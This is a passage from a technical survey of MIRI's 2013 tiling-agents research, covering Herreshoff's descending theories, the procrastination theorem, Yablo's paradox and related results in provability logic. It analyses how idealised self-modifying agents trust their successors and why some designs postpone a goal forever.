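The theorem leaves a gap. It allows each theory to trust the next, provided that PA cannot prove this about the whole sequence at once. Herreshoff used the gap by putting a condition in front of each axiom. The condition concerns Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation of modern mathematics, which is much stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. Let T be PA from here on, and let ψ(n) be the sentence

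"n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF".

The repaired theory T–n consists of T and the axioms

ψ(n) → (□φ → φ), one for each formula φ,

where □ again stands for provability in T–(n+1). In words, T–n trusts T–(n+1) unless the number n happens to code a contradiction in ZF. As before, φ may contain a variable, and the axiom then covers all its values.

If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians think, no number codes such a proof and every ψ(n) is true. T can also prove each ψ(n) by decoding n and checking that the result is not a ZF proof of 0 = 1. Once T–n has proved ψ(n), the condition has no effect, and T–n trusts T–(n+1) completely.

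However, T cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n. That statement expresses the consistency of ZF, and ZF proves everything about numbers that PA proves, so if PA proved it, ZF would prove its own consistency. PA cannot even prove that it has a proof of each ψ(n), although it can prove that it has a proof of each instance of Goodstein's theorem.

This is enough to block the translation. Raising the indices turns ψ(0) into ψ(1) and ψ(1) into ψ(2). To show that every proof in T–0 remains valid after this change, T–0 would have to prove that all the conditions hold, but it can only prove each one separately.

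An agent can use the repaired theories without trouble. Suppose A1 reasons in T–0 and wants to build A0, which reasons in T–1. A1 checks that 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF. It can then prove, as it could not before, that if A0 proves an action leads to ∅ or G, the action does lead to ∅ or G. When A0 builds a successor in T–2, it checks the number 1, and the agent in T–1,000,000 checks 1,000,000. Every check succeeds if ZF is consistent, and no agent needs a deadline in its criterion of action.

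### Looking for the first bad line

We still need to show that the repair works and that T–0 doesn't reach a contradiction by some less obvious route. To prove this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff assume that T–0 does reach a contradiction and trace the falsehood from each theory to the next.

The argument takes place in a theory that extends T with a predicate for "true sentence of arithmetic". Tarski's theorem allows this because the predicate is a new symbol and applies only to sentences that do not contain it. ZF can define the same notion of truth, so ZF proves everything the extended theory proves about numbers.

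1. Suppose that T–0 proves 0 = 1. The last line of the proof is false, so the proof has a first false line.
2. Logic leads from true lines only to true lines, so the first false line must be an axiom. It is not an axiom of T, since those are all true. So it has the form "if ψ(0), then if T–1 proves φ, then φ".
3. An if-then sentence is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. So ψ(0) is true, T–1 proves φ, and φ is false.
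4. T–1 now has a proof that ends in a false line, and this proof too has a first false line. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true, and T–2 proves something false.
5. The same step applies at every n. So, by induction, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

The extended theory therefore proves that *if T–0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent*. Suppose T–0 were inconsistent. The extended theory could then check T–0's proof of 0 = 1 and prove that ZF is consistent. ZF would also prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so is T–0.

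If T–1 proved 0 = 1, T–0 could prove that it did, and since T–0 trusts T–1, T–0 would also prove 0 = 1. T–0 is consistent, so T–1 is too. By the same argument, T–2 is consistent because T–1 is, and so on for every later theory.

The proof assumes that ZF is consistent and that ZF can prove T sound. The second assumption holds when T is PA. For a much stronger T, we would have to replace ZF with an even stronger theory.

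When Yudkowsky announced the draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he warned that nobody had reviewed it and that it might contain mathematical errors. But a second, shorter proof reaches the same conclusion on this point and gives it good independent support. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Fallenstein uses this proof for a related sequence that gives up most of the trust in order to be sound. Łełyk and Walsh use it for a sequence almost identical to Herreshoff's.

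The second proof works inside ZF and assumes that ZF is inconsistent. Suppose the smallest number that codes a contradiction is 3. Then the condition in T–3 fails, so the axioms of T–3 that begin with it are vacuously true and add nothing, and T–3 proves the same things as T. T–2 trusts T–3, so it amounts to T+1. Each earlier theory is one level higher, so T–1 amounts to T+2.

| Theory | Its condition, if 3 codes a contradiction in ZF | What the theory amounts to |
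|---|---|---|
| T–0 | true | T+3 |
| T–1 | true | T+2 |
| T–2 | true | T+1 |
| T–3 | false | T |

ZF proves that every theory on the finite ladder is consistent, whatever its height. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T–0 is consistent, or equivalently, that if T–0 is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. The argument then continues as before.

Logicians had already studied sequences like this. In the 1988 Utrecht preprint *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, Visser contrasts them with ascending hierarchies. One can think of an ascending hierarchy as growing over time, as someone reflects on what they already accept and adds the result as a new axiom. Visser says descending hierarchies "rest on presumption". According to Łełyk and Walsh, Visser constructed a computable sequence of consistent theories in which each proves every instance of the soundness schema for the next, the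 property Herreshoff wanted.

Such theories do not turn up in ordinary mathematics. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) call it an empirical fact that the theories mathematicians naturally study are well-ordered by strength, so no chain of them descends forever. All known exceptions are artificial. Herreshoff's theories certainly are, because nobody would have reason to believe their axioms without first knowing what they were for.

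### A false belief about set theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a serious flaw in the repaired theories themselves. Each T–n proves that ZF is inconsistent.

The plain sequence explains why. Add to every T–n the further axiom that ZF is consistent, and call the results the enlarged theories.

1. The new axiom implies every condition ψ(n) at once. So the enlarged T–n trusts the original T–(n+1) without having to check anything.
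2. It also trusts the enlarged T–(n+1). If the enlarged T–(n+1) proves φ, then the original T–(n+1) proves "if ZF is consistent, then φ". The enlarged T–n accepts that sentence because it trusts the original T–(n+1), and it accepts φ because of its own new axiom.
3. So each enlarged theory trusts the next unconditionally, and PA can prove this about all of them together. They have the same defect as the plain sequence, and they are inconsistent for the same reason.
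4. When adding a sentence to a theory produces a contradiction, the theory already refutes that sentence. So the original T–n proves that ZF is inconsistent.

If ZF is consistent, this theorem of T–n is false, so T–n is unsound. T–n is also ω-inconsistent and has only nonstandard models, like PA with the added axiom "PA proves 0 = 1".

The false theorem can affect what an agent does. Suppose that an agent in T–0 could load the crate onto a boat whose computer searches through all the proofs in ZF and steers for the warehouse dock as soon as it finds a contradiction. T–0 proves that the search will succeed. If the rest of the machinery is reliable, the agent can prove that loading the crate leads to G, so its criterion of action permits loading it. But the boat would stay at sea forever. Every line in the agent's proof follows from its axioms, and the agent would not find a contradiction in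 them however long it watched the boat.

The belief about ZF also affects how the agent sees its own successors. An agent in T–0 concludes that some number N is the first to code a contradiction in ZF. It can then carry out the reasoning in the table with N in place of 3, so it expects that the agent in T–N will have only T to reason with and will be unable to approve a successor as its predecessors did. The agent therefore believes that its line of successors will end after some finite time, although it can't say when. It can rule out any particular date by checking the corresponding number, and we can see from outside that the line need never end.

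Replacing the condition about ZF with one about PA, such as "n doesn't code a contradiction in PA", would make T–0 inconsistent. T–0 trusts T–1, which contains PA, so T–0 proves that PA is consistent. But by the four steps above, with PA in place of ZF, T–0 would also prove that PA is inconsistent. The condition therefore has to concern a theory whose consistency the T–n cannot prove, and they then prove that this theory is inconsistent. More generally, if T can prove each instance of a condition separately, but adding "the condition always holds" to T produces a contradiction, then T proves that the condition fails somewhere, and so T is unsound.

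### What the descending theories gain

The agent has to accept a false belief, but it gets more mathematics than Tκ provides. Every T–n contains T and trusts it, so every agent in the line can trust at least the mathematics of the base theory T, however many hand-overs have taken place.

Every theory in the sequence is stronger than T. Since T–(n+1) contains T, and T–n trusts T–(n+1), T–n contains T+1. This holds for every n, so T–(n+1) also contains T+1, and T–n therefore contains T+2. Repeating the argument shows that every T–n contains T+k for every finite k. An agent using T–1,000,000 can still prove Goodstein's theorem, which an agent can no longer prove after stepping down from PA+1 to PA.

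Each hand-over in this sequence loses some theorems. T–n proves that T–(n+1) is consistent, but by Gödel's theorem T–(n+1) cannot prove its own consistency. The theorems on the finite ladder are never lost, so the losses would probably matter little to an agent moving crates. A successor in Tκ can prove everything its parent can, but neither can prove Goodstein's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also claim that the descending theories meet a puzzle about rational belief that the mathematician Nik Weaver raised in 2005 in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*. The puzzle concerns predicativism, the view that sets have to be built up from below. According to the standard account, a predicativist can prove that each ordinal below a certain limit, called Γ₀, is well-ordered, but can never accept all these proofs at once and so prove the same of Γ₀ itself. Weaver found this hard to believe. If we can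 see that the predicativist would accept a proof for every case, the predicativist should be able to see it too. It is hard to think of plausible beliefs that would let someone see this and still stop them from accepting all the cases together.

PA can prove that it has a proof of Goodstein's theorem for each starting number, but it can't conclude that every sequence ends. An agent in T–n can draw that conclusion once it proves that PA has these proofs. Likewise, if it can show that T–(n+1) proves every case of a statement, it can conclude that the statement holds in general. In Tκ, the corresponding step gives only "if κ > 0, then every sequence ends", and the agent can't remove the condition.

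I think the claim holds only with a qualification that Weaver himself supplies. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a reply to the tiling paper, Weaver (2013) asks whether a single theory S could always infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, S proves A(n)". He shows that no consistent theory of the kind considered here can.

Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that it proves every A(n) by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, S can verify this by a finite check. If n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So if S could always step from this to the general statement that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

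T–0 can therefore take the step for T–1's proofs, which is enough for judging a successor whose proofs are in T–1. But the original puzzle was about a person considering what they themselves would accept, and T–0, like any other consistent theory, can't take the step for its own proofs.

The two answers also differ in how an agent regards the future of its line of successors. Under the post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one commenter suggested that agents using the unknown number κ must also think their line finite, because eventually the nth agent will discover that κ is not greater than n. The reply was that such an agent never discovers anything about κ. It can always approve another agent like itself, and its theory proves that it can. It believes that if κ were zero it might approve an inconsistent successor, but its goal extends only to a deadline set by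 κ, so this possibility doesn't count against the plan. An agent in T–0 has no such deadline. It can aim for the crate to reach the warehouse at any time, while believing that one of its successors will be the last.

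## The proof that such agents postpone their goal forever, December 2013

Herreshoff's agents need no deadline, so each can leave the timing of its goal to its successors. Members of the MIRI workshops found that this leads the agents to postpone the goal forever. If each agent in an endless line trusts the next and none cares when the goal is achieved, each can prove that a later agent will achieve it, and none ever does.

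### The button

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the plainest version of the story. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed and does not care when. At each tick of the clock it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next tick. The agent reasons like this:

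1. Suppose I don't press the button now. At the next tick I will either press it or not.
2. If I press it then, the button gets pressed.
3. If I don't, it will be because I have found a proof that the button gets pressed later anyway. What I prove is true, so the button gets pressed.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I needn't press it now.

The agent waits. At the next tick nothing has changed, so it reasons the same way and waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

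Lines 1 and 2 are harmless, and line 3 describes the agent's program correctly. The problem is the trust in line 3. Each agent is right if the next one is, but nothing makes any of them right. The reasoning resembles an induction with a step from each case to the next but no base case.

A finite chain of theories has a lowest theory, so the same reasoning only delays the button press. Suppose the chain starts at T+7 and every agent from the eighth on reasons in T. To wait, the eighth agent would need a proof in T that a later agent presses. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every later agent would find a proof that it could wait, and nobody would press. A proof in T that somebody presses would therefore yield a proof in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out if T is consistent. The eighth agent finds no such proof and presses. The first seven agents reason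 in theories that prove T consistent, so they can foresee this and wait, and the button is pressed seven ticks late. If the chain started at T+1,000,000, the delay would be a million ticks.

Pressing achieves the goal, so a designer could make the agent prefer it to waiting, and this particular button would then get pressed. But the criterion of action was meant to guarantee that whatever passes it leads to the goal, and waiting passes at every tick without ever leading to the goal. The preference also would not repair the agent's theory, which would still prove a false sentence about what agents without the preference do.

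### The theorem

Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, turned the story into a theorem about theories, which he credits to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The write-up dates from December 2013, but the work behind it, to which Jacob Hilton also contributed, took place mostly at earlier workshops. Fallenstein writes in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) that results had often taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so participants at the workshop of 14 to 20 December tried writing them up at once, in "quick and somewhat dirty form". MIRI announced the resulting notes on 31 December.

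*The Procrastination Theorem: if U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on is an endless sequence of theories extending PA, and each proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models.*

In other words, each theory trusts the next. The proof also assumes that a computer, given n, can list the axioms of Uₙ. This assumption was later disputed.

To prove the theorem, we give each theory an agent and describe what the agents do in the language of arithmetic. Let Later(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses". The rule for agent n is:

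agent n presses exactly when Uₙ does not prove Later(n).

The rule is circular because Later(n) is about agents that follow the rule. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a variable gives a formula "agent n presses" for which PA proves that the rule holds for every n.

The first half of the proof shows that Uₙ proves Later(n), whatever n is. The following argument takes place inside Uₙ.

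1. Suppose that no agent after agent n presses.
2. Then agent n+1 does not press. By the rule, Uₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1).
3. Uₙ₊₁ is sound, so Later(n+1) is true, and some agent after agent n+1 presses.
4. That agent also comes after agent n, which contradicts line 1. So some agent after agent n presses.

Only line 3 uses trust. Line 4 is Later(n), so Uₙ proves it, and the same argument works for every theory in the sequence. The second half of the proof describes the agents from outside.

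5. Every Uₙ proves Later(n). By the rule, no agent presses.
6. So Later(n) is false for every n, and every Uₙ has proved something false. None of the theories is sound.
7. Take any particular agent, say agent 1,000,000. A computer can find the proof of Later(1,000,000) in U₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and PA can check it. So PA proves that agent 1,000,000 does not press, and it proves the same about every other agent one at a time.
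8. Each Uₙ contains PA. So it proves that some agent presses, and it proves of agent 0, agent 1, agent 2 and each of the others that this agent does not. It is ω-inconsistent.
9. In any model of Uₙ, some element k satisfies "agent k presses", and k is none of the ordinary numbers. So the model is nonstandard.

The proof does not assume that the theories are consistent. If they are inconsistent, they have no models, and the theorem holds trivially. If they are consistent, as Herreshoff's are, the button gets pressed in their models, but only at a tick that counting up from 0 never reaches.

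No program can follow the agents' rule exactly, because it would have to establish that no proof of any length exists. A real agent would search for proofs up to some length and press if it found none. The argument still works with this rule, as long as the limit is high enough to include the proof in lines 1 to 4, which is short if the proofs of soundness are short. The false theorem then has a simpler form, because running a particular agent's search shows whether it presses, which makes Later(n) a Σ1 sentence.

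With either rule, line 3 relies on a proof that something will happen at some unspecified time. A Π1 sentence, such as "the crate is undamaged at every tick", could not replace that claim. The theorem therefore does not apply to the sequence of theories in Fallenstein's note from the same workshop, which are sound and trust one another only about Π1 sentences.

### What the waiting agents believe

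Herreshoff's theories T–0, T–1, T–2, ... satisfy the conditions of the theorem if ZF is consistent. They were already known to be unsound, because each proves that ZF is inconsistent. The new theorem shows that any sequence of theories that a computer can list, and in which each theory trusts the next, will prove falsehoods. Replacing ZF with another condition or rearranging the axioms therefore would not avoid the problem.

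Herreshoff's agents can even infer from their false belief about ZF which agent will press. They expect it to be the agent in T–N, where N supposedly codes the first contradiction in ZF. Like the eighth agent on the ladder, that agent has only T to reason with. It cannot prove that a later agent presses, because all the later theories contain T and nobody would press if T were inconsistent, so it presses. T–0 proves that T is consistent, so this reasoning about agent N can be carried out in T–0.

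Each actual agent checks its own number, finds that it does not encode a contradiction, concludes that it is not agent N, and waits. It can make the same check for any specific later agent. An agent in T–0 can therefore prove that the button won't be pressed in the first billion ticks. It still believes that the button will be pressed eventually, and no amount of waiting contradicts this, because its theory doesn't specify when.

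The agent would notice the problem if it could go through lines 1 to 5 for all the agents together. This is possible in the plain sequence, where PA proves in a single statement that every theory trusts the next. PA can then prove that every theory proves that a later agent presses, and so that no agent ever presses. T–0 contains PA, so it proves this too, but it also proves that some agent does press. The button argument is therefore a second proof that the plain sequence is inconsistent.

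Herreshoff's condition prevents the contradiction, because an agent can check the numbers only one at a time and so cannot prove that every agent waits. The same limitation also keeps the agent waiting.

### Sequences that no formula describes

A reader commenting on Fallenstein's post about the workshop objected that the proof relies on an assumption missing from Yudkowsky's note. The agents' rule contains "Uₙ proves Later(n)" with n as a variable. Writing this requires one formula of arithmetic that works for all the theories in the sequence. But each theory might be the output of some program without any formula describing which program comes at which place. Then the rule could not be written, and the theories might be sound.

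Fallenstein accepted the correction. The reader granted that the correction makes no difference to an AI, which could not use a sequence it couldn't compute, but thought that computable sequences were useless too, because any computable sequence of theories can be collapsed into a single theory that contains them all. An agent would then, on the reader's view, have no reason to use the sequence.

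Fallenstein replied that in this case the collapsed theory is U₀, the first in the sequence. Suppose Uₙ₊₁ proves φ. The proof is a finite string that PA can check, so PA proves "Uₙ₊₁ proves φ". Uₙ contains PA, so it proves this too, and because it trusts Uₙ₊₁, it then proves φ. Each theory therefore contains the next, and U₀ contains all of them. The reader doubted that this would hold for unsound theories, but the argument doesn't use soundness, only the fact that PA can check any proof it is given.

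An agent in U₀ can approve a successor in U₁ but not one in U₀, so it does not follow that an agent could use U₀ for everything. Fallenstein added that the reader's argument would rule out too much. Adding an axiom that U₀ is consistent produces a theory stronger than U₀, and the same is true of PA or any other sound theory, so an agent that refused every theory weaker than some other could never choose one. Fallenstein still did not want to use an unsound theory in practice, and referred the reader to the sound sequence in the companion note.

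The reader only suggested that a sound sequence might exist if no formula has to describe it, but such a sequence does exist. In 1968 Joseph Harrison published a study of orderings of the natural numbers in which a computer can decide which of two numbers comes first. These orderings have endless descending chains, but no formula of arithmetic can describe any of these chains, even if the formula can refer to a complete list of the true sentences of arithmetic.

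Each number in the ordering gets its own theory, consisting of PA and the soundness schema for every theory whose number comes earlier. If one of these theories were unsound, one of its axioms would be false, so some earlier theory would be unsound, and then one earlier than that. By always choosing the earlier unsound theory with the numerically smallest number, we would get an endless descending chain that could be described using a list of the true sentences of arithmetic. The ordering has no endless descending chain that can be described this way, so all the theories are sound. Along any of its endless descending chains that can't be described this way, each theory proves the next one sound.

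This does not help an agent. If each agent in a line used a program to choose its successor's theory, an endless line would give a descending chain that a computer could list. The ordering contains no such chain, so the line must stop after finitely many hand-overs, as it does with ordinals.

### Yablo's paradox

If we replace proof with truth in the agents' rule, each agent presses exactly when no later agent presses. No line of agents can follow this rule. Suppose agent 5 presses. Then no agent after 5 presses, including agent 6. But since no agent after 6 presses either, the rule requires agent 6 to press, which is a contradiction. So agent 5 cannot press, and by the same argument neither can any other agent. But if no agent presses, the rule requires them all to press.

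The philosopher Stephen Yablo published a version of this paradox in 1985, about sentences instead of agents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* reprints his example, an endless list in which each sentence states that all the later ones are untrue. Yablo wanted to show that a paradox does not need self-reference. Unlike the liar sentence, "this sentence is untrue", each of his sentences refers only to later ones. He did not consider the example very important at first, because it seemed to pose no new technical problem for the leading formal theories of truth.

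Philosophers have also turned it into a decision problem. *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* describes a man who must choose each day whether to press "Yablo's Button", which dispenses a chocolate the first time and gives a painful zap every time after that. A display tells him which he would get. If the days stretch back without a first day, he cannot always have followed the seemingly obvious policy of pressing when the display promises chocolate and not otherwise, for the same reason that the agents cannot follow their rule. In the workshop's version, there is no penalty for pressing late, and the workshop's agents act on what they can prove, so they can all follow their rule by never pressing.

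The case in which all the agents reason in one theory lies between the paradox about truth and the theorem about an endless sequence of theories. Leach-Krouse (2011) worked it out, without referring to agents, in *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness*, two years before the workshop. Each sentence on one of the paper's lists states that a certain theory refutes every later sentence on the list. Its negation states that the theory fails to refute some later sentence. If all the agents use that theory, the negation has exactly the form of "some later agent presses".

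Leach-Krouse proves that the theory is consistent exactly when it does not prove that a later agent presses. If the theory is consistent, an agent that reasons in it therefore has no reason to wait and presses at once, as the eighth agent on the ladder does. The Procrastination Theorem replaces the single theory with a sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, and this trust lets each one prove that a later agent presses.

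In another of Leach-Krouse's lists, each sentence states that all the later ones are provable. Löb's theorem shows that every sentence on this list is provable, and so they are all true. An endless chain in which each member relies on the next can therefore succeed. The sentences in this chain are true as long as the later ones are provable, whereas the agents' goal is achieved only if somebody presses the button.

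### Consistent theories of truth with no standard model

Yablo's list and Herreshoff's theories seem to differ, since the list leads to a contradiction and the theories are consistent. The difference depends on how we state the principles about truth. Ketland (2005), in *Yablo's Paradox and ω-inconsistency*, argues that the paradox is an "ω-paradox" rather than strictly a paradox, because on a natural formalisation the sentences are consistent but ω-inconsistent.

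To see how this is possible, suppose each sentence on the list has its own axiom. The axiom for sentence 0 is "sentence 0 is true exactly when all the later ones are untrue", and the others follow the same pattern. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, say those for the first hundred sentences, 0 to 99. Those axioms all hold if sentence 100 is true and every other sentence is untrue, so no contradiction follows. But the full set of axioms does imply that each particular sentence is untrue. Since sentence 0 is untrue, it also implies that some later sentence is true. That true sentence has no ordinary place on the list, just as the agent that presses does so at no ordinary tick. To get a contradiction, we would need the axioms as one general statement about all the sentences, just as PA would need to prove in one statement that every theory in the agents'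 sequence trusts the next.

In 1989 Visser, who had studied descending hierarchies of theories, described the same pattern in a descending hierarchy of truth predicates. The standard way to avoid the liar paradox, due to Tarski, is to start with a language that has no word for truth, add a truth predicate that applies to sentences of that language, then add a second predicate that applies to sentences containing the first, and continue upwards. Visser considered a hierarchy with no bottom, in which truth predicate 0 applies to sentences that contain predicates 1, 2, 3 and so on, predicate 1 applies to sentences that contain predicates 2, 3 and so on, and the pattern never ends.

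The hierarchy is consistent because any single proof mentions only finitely many of these predicates, and we can interpret those in Tarski's way, starting with the highest-numbered one. But it has no standard model, because we can write Yablo's list in it, with sentence n saying that every later sentence is untrue according to predicate n+1. Herreshoff's agents are in a similar position, with "provable in T–(n+1), and therefore true" in place of a truth predicate.

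Vann McGee had shown in 1985 that a single truth predicate can cause the same trouble. He considered theories of arithmetic with an added truth predicate that meets four conditions:

- If the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true.
- Whatever follows from truths by logic is true.
- No sentence is true together with its negation.
- If every instance of a general statement is true, the general statement is true.

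All four look like properties anyone would want truth to have. But the diagonal lemma gives a sentence γ that amounts to "at least one of the following is false: γ is true; it is true that γ is true; it is true that it is true that γ is true; and so on".

Suppose γ were false. Then every item on the list would hold, and each would be true, because the next item states that it is. By the fourth condition, it would be true that the whole list holds, which amounts to the negation of γ. But the first item states that γ is true, so γ and its negation would both be true, which violates the third condition. The theory therefore proves γ. By the first condition, it also proves that γ is true, then that this is true, and so on, so it proves each item on the list separately while also proving that one of them fails.

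In all these results, a theory proves that something happens somewhere along an endless sequence, but also proves, for each place in the sequence, that it doesn't happen there. The results of Yablo, Visser and McGee use a new symbol for truth whose axioms we choose, so we can respond by weakening them. The theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong needs no new symbol, because provability can be defined in arithmetic. The false theorem is therefore an ordinary statement about numbers, and an agent that checks proofs mechanically can act on it. The only axioms left to weaken are those that let the agent trust its successor.

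### A later theorem about descending sequences

Pakhomov and Walsh's *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* also rules out endless descending sequences of theories that trust one another. They wanted to explain why only artificial theories form such sequences. Their explanation is that the sequences disappear if we require more trust between the theories and require more of each theory's theorems to be true.

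Pakhomov and Walsh consider theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers. The weakest is ACA₀, which proves the same sentences of pure arithmetic as PA. The trust concerns Π¹₁ sentences, which have the form "every set of numbers has this property", where arithmetic can express the property. One example is "this ordering is a well-ordering", since it concerns every non-empty set of numbers. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite sequence of theories in which each extends ACA₀, proves only true Π¹₁ sentences, and proves that the next theory proves only true Π¹₁ sentences.

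The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and does not involve agents or lists. Suppose there were a forbidden sequence, beginning with U₀ and U₁. U₀ cannot prove that there is no endless sequence starting from U₁ in which each theory trusts the next, because that statement would be a false Π¹₁ sentence. It is Π¹₁ because a sequence of theories can be coded as a set of numbers. So we can add to U₀ the statement that such a sequence does start from U₁, without causing a contradiction. U₀ also proves that U₁ is sound for Π¹₁ sentences, so the enlarged theory proves that a forbidden sequence exists. This shows that ACA₀ is consistent with the existence of a forbidden sequence. But we can carry out the whole argument in ACA₀ together with the assumption that a forbidden sequence exists. That theory would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, and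 there is no forbidden sequence.

The argument treats a sequence as a set of numbers, so it covers every sequence, including those that no formula describes, and the objection to the 2013 theorem does not apply to it. The sound theories built on Harrison's orderings do not conflict with it either, because they trust one another only about arithmetic. Pakhomov and Walsh use the result to assign a rank to each theory that proves only true Π¹₁ sentences. The rank is an ordinal that measures how far one can descend from the theory by this kind of trust. Herreshoff's theories, rebuilt on ACA₀, would have no such rank, because each proves that somebody presses the button, which is a false sentence of arithmetic and therefore a false Π¹₁ sentence.

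## Whether agents using the unknown number also postpone, 2013 to 2014

Agents that reason in Tκ do not put off pressing the button forever. If such an agent must prove that somebody will press the button, it presses at the first tick. The Procrastination Theorem in Yudkowsky's note does not cover these agents, because it requires each theory to trust the next without conditions, and Tκ trusts its own proofs only if κ is above zero. The theorem therefore leaves open whether they postpone, so this section derives the answer below from the axioms of Tκ rather than taking it from the workshop papers.

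### The button in Tκ

Let every agent reason in Tκ, and let agent n act at tick n. As before, Later(n) is the sentence "some agent after agent n presses", and agent n waits only if Tκ proves Later(n). Herreshoff's agents could prove this sentence in four lines. In Tκ, the same four lines become:

1. Suppose that no agent after agent n presses.
2. Then agent n+1 waits, so Tκ proves Later(n+1).
3. If κ > 0, Later(n+1) is true. (It does not mention κ, so lowering κ leaves it unchanged.)
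4. That contradicts line 1. So *if κ > 0*, some agent after agent n presses.

Agent n needs line 4 without its condition, but Tκ cannot prove that κ is not zero. If κ is zero, the added axioms give the agent no reason to believe anything a successor has proved.

No proof of Later(n) exists in Tκ. By the argument about the eighth agent on the ladder, such a proof would yield a proof in Tκ of Tκ's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Agent 0 therefore finds no proof and presses the button.

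Soundness gives a more general reason. Suppose identical agents all search for a proof of the same sentence, "somebody presses the button at some tick", up to the same maximum length. The search is mechanical, so either all of them find a proof or none does. If they all found one, they would all wait, and the sentence would be false. A sound theory proves no false sentences, so none of them finds a proof.

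Agents that differ can sometimes wait with good reason. Agent 0 might search so much further than agent 1 that it can run agent 1's whole search, see that the search fails, and so prove that agent 1 presses. Agent 0 then waits one tick, and agent 1 presses. An agent with a sound theory can therefore delay, but if it waits because it has proved that somebody will press, somebody will. The same holds for the sound theories in Fallenstein's note from the December workshop, even though they form an infinite descending sequence.

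We could also try the deadline that let agents in Tκ look after an undamaged crate, and require the agent at tick t to prove that somebody presses by tick t + κ. If κ is zero, the deadline is the current tick, and an agent that waits misses it. Tκ is sound for κ = 0 too, so it cannot prove that waiting meets the deadline, and no agent can use such a proof to justify waiting. With the crate, A1 could handle the case κ = 0 by checking that the crate was undamaged now, but the corresponding check fails for a button that nobody has pressed yet.

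An agent using Tκ avoids the paradox by pressing at once, as a designer would want, but it does so because it cannot rely on anyone else to press. This inability to trust a successor becomes a handicap when a task needs one. Suppose A1 can load the crate onto a truck but only A0 can drive. If A1 must prove that the crate will arrive, it has to rely on A0's proofs, which it cannot do when κ = 0. A1 therefore cannot approve A0 unless it can work out the whole journey itself.

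### Harmless waiting

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion does let A1 build A0, because it only requires the agent to prove that its action leads to ∅ or G for κ steps, and the null outcome is acceptable. An agent at the button can prove this about waiting, since nothing changes at this tick and the moving deadline that protected the crate covers whatever its successor does. The same argument works even if nobody ever moves the crate.

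Waiting forever therefore satisfies the criterion at every tick. No agent proves anything false, since each proves only that waiting does no harm. Under this criterion, agents in Tκ can wait without proving that somebody will press the button, whereas Herreshoff's agents wait because they have proved it.

Pressing the button also meets the criterion, so what the agent does depends on which permitted action it tries first. A preference for pressing would again get this button pressed, but it would not determine which successor the agent chooses. One design for A0 might drive the crate to the warehouse, and another might search for proofs for a while, give up and leave the truck parked. A1 can prove both designs harmless, and because the criterion guarantees only harmlessness, it gives A1 no reason to favour the one that delivers.

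### How strength can fall with κ

MIRI's December 2013 collection includes Fallenstein's note "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism". The axioms of Tκ show one way strength can decrease. The account here is again derived from those axioms, not from the note.

Which sentences of ordinary arithmetic follow from the axioms depends on the value of κ. If κ = 0, only the theorems of T follow. If κ = 1, the axioms also include trust in whatever Tκ proves about κ = 0, which amounts to trust in T, so the result is T+1. If κ = 2, the result is T+2, and so on. Each hand-over lowers κ by one, and so lowers the strength of the reasoning by one level. If κ stands for 2, A2's reasoning has the strength of T+2, A1's that of T+1 and A0's that of T.

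All three agents still have the same axioms and can prove the same theorems. The loss limits what a parent can infer from its offspring's proofs. Suppose A0 proves "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence ends". Its parent, A1, can infer only that every sequence ends if κ > 1. A1 could prove the stronger version itself, but it would have to repeat A0's work.

If the designers give the first agent Fallenstein's extra axiom K = 12, with □ still referring to the old theory, the loss becomes a difference in which theorems the agents can prove. By the reasoning above, the enlarged theory has the strength of T+12. It proves Goodstein's theorem, which successors reasoning in the old theory cannot prove. In the button problem, an agent with this axiom can prove that the old theory is consistent, and hence that its successor will press. So it leaves the button to its successor, which presses it after one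 tick rather than twelve because it doesn't have the extra axiom.

When the goal is only to avoid harm, the moving deadline makes up for much of this weakness. Suppose A1 could hang the crate from a crane whose computer searches for a contradiction in PA and drops the crate if it finds one. If T is PA, it cannot prove that the crane will never drop the crate. But A1 needs to prove only that the crate is safe through tick t + κ. If κ = 0, A1 checks what the computer does at tick t. If κ > 0, the axiom for 0 = 1 implies that PA is consistent, so the computer finds nothing. If the computer looked for a contradiction in PA+1 instead, A1 would check two ticks and use the extra proof strength available when κ is at least 2. Each stronger theory in the sequence PA+2, PA+3 and so on requires checking one more tick. A0 can reason the same way from its own tick, so this method still works when A0 hands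 over to A1.

### An oracle that always answers yes

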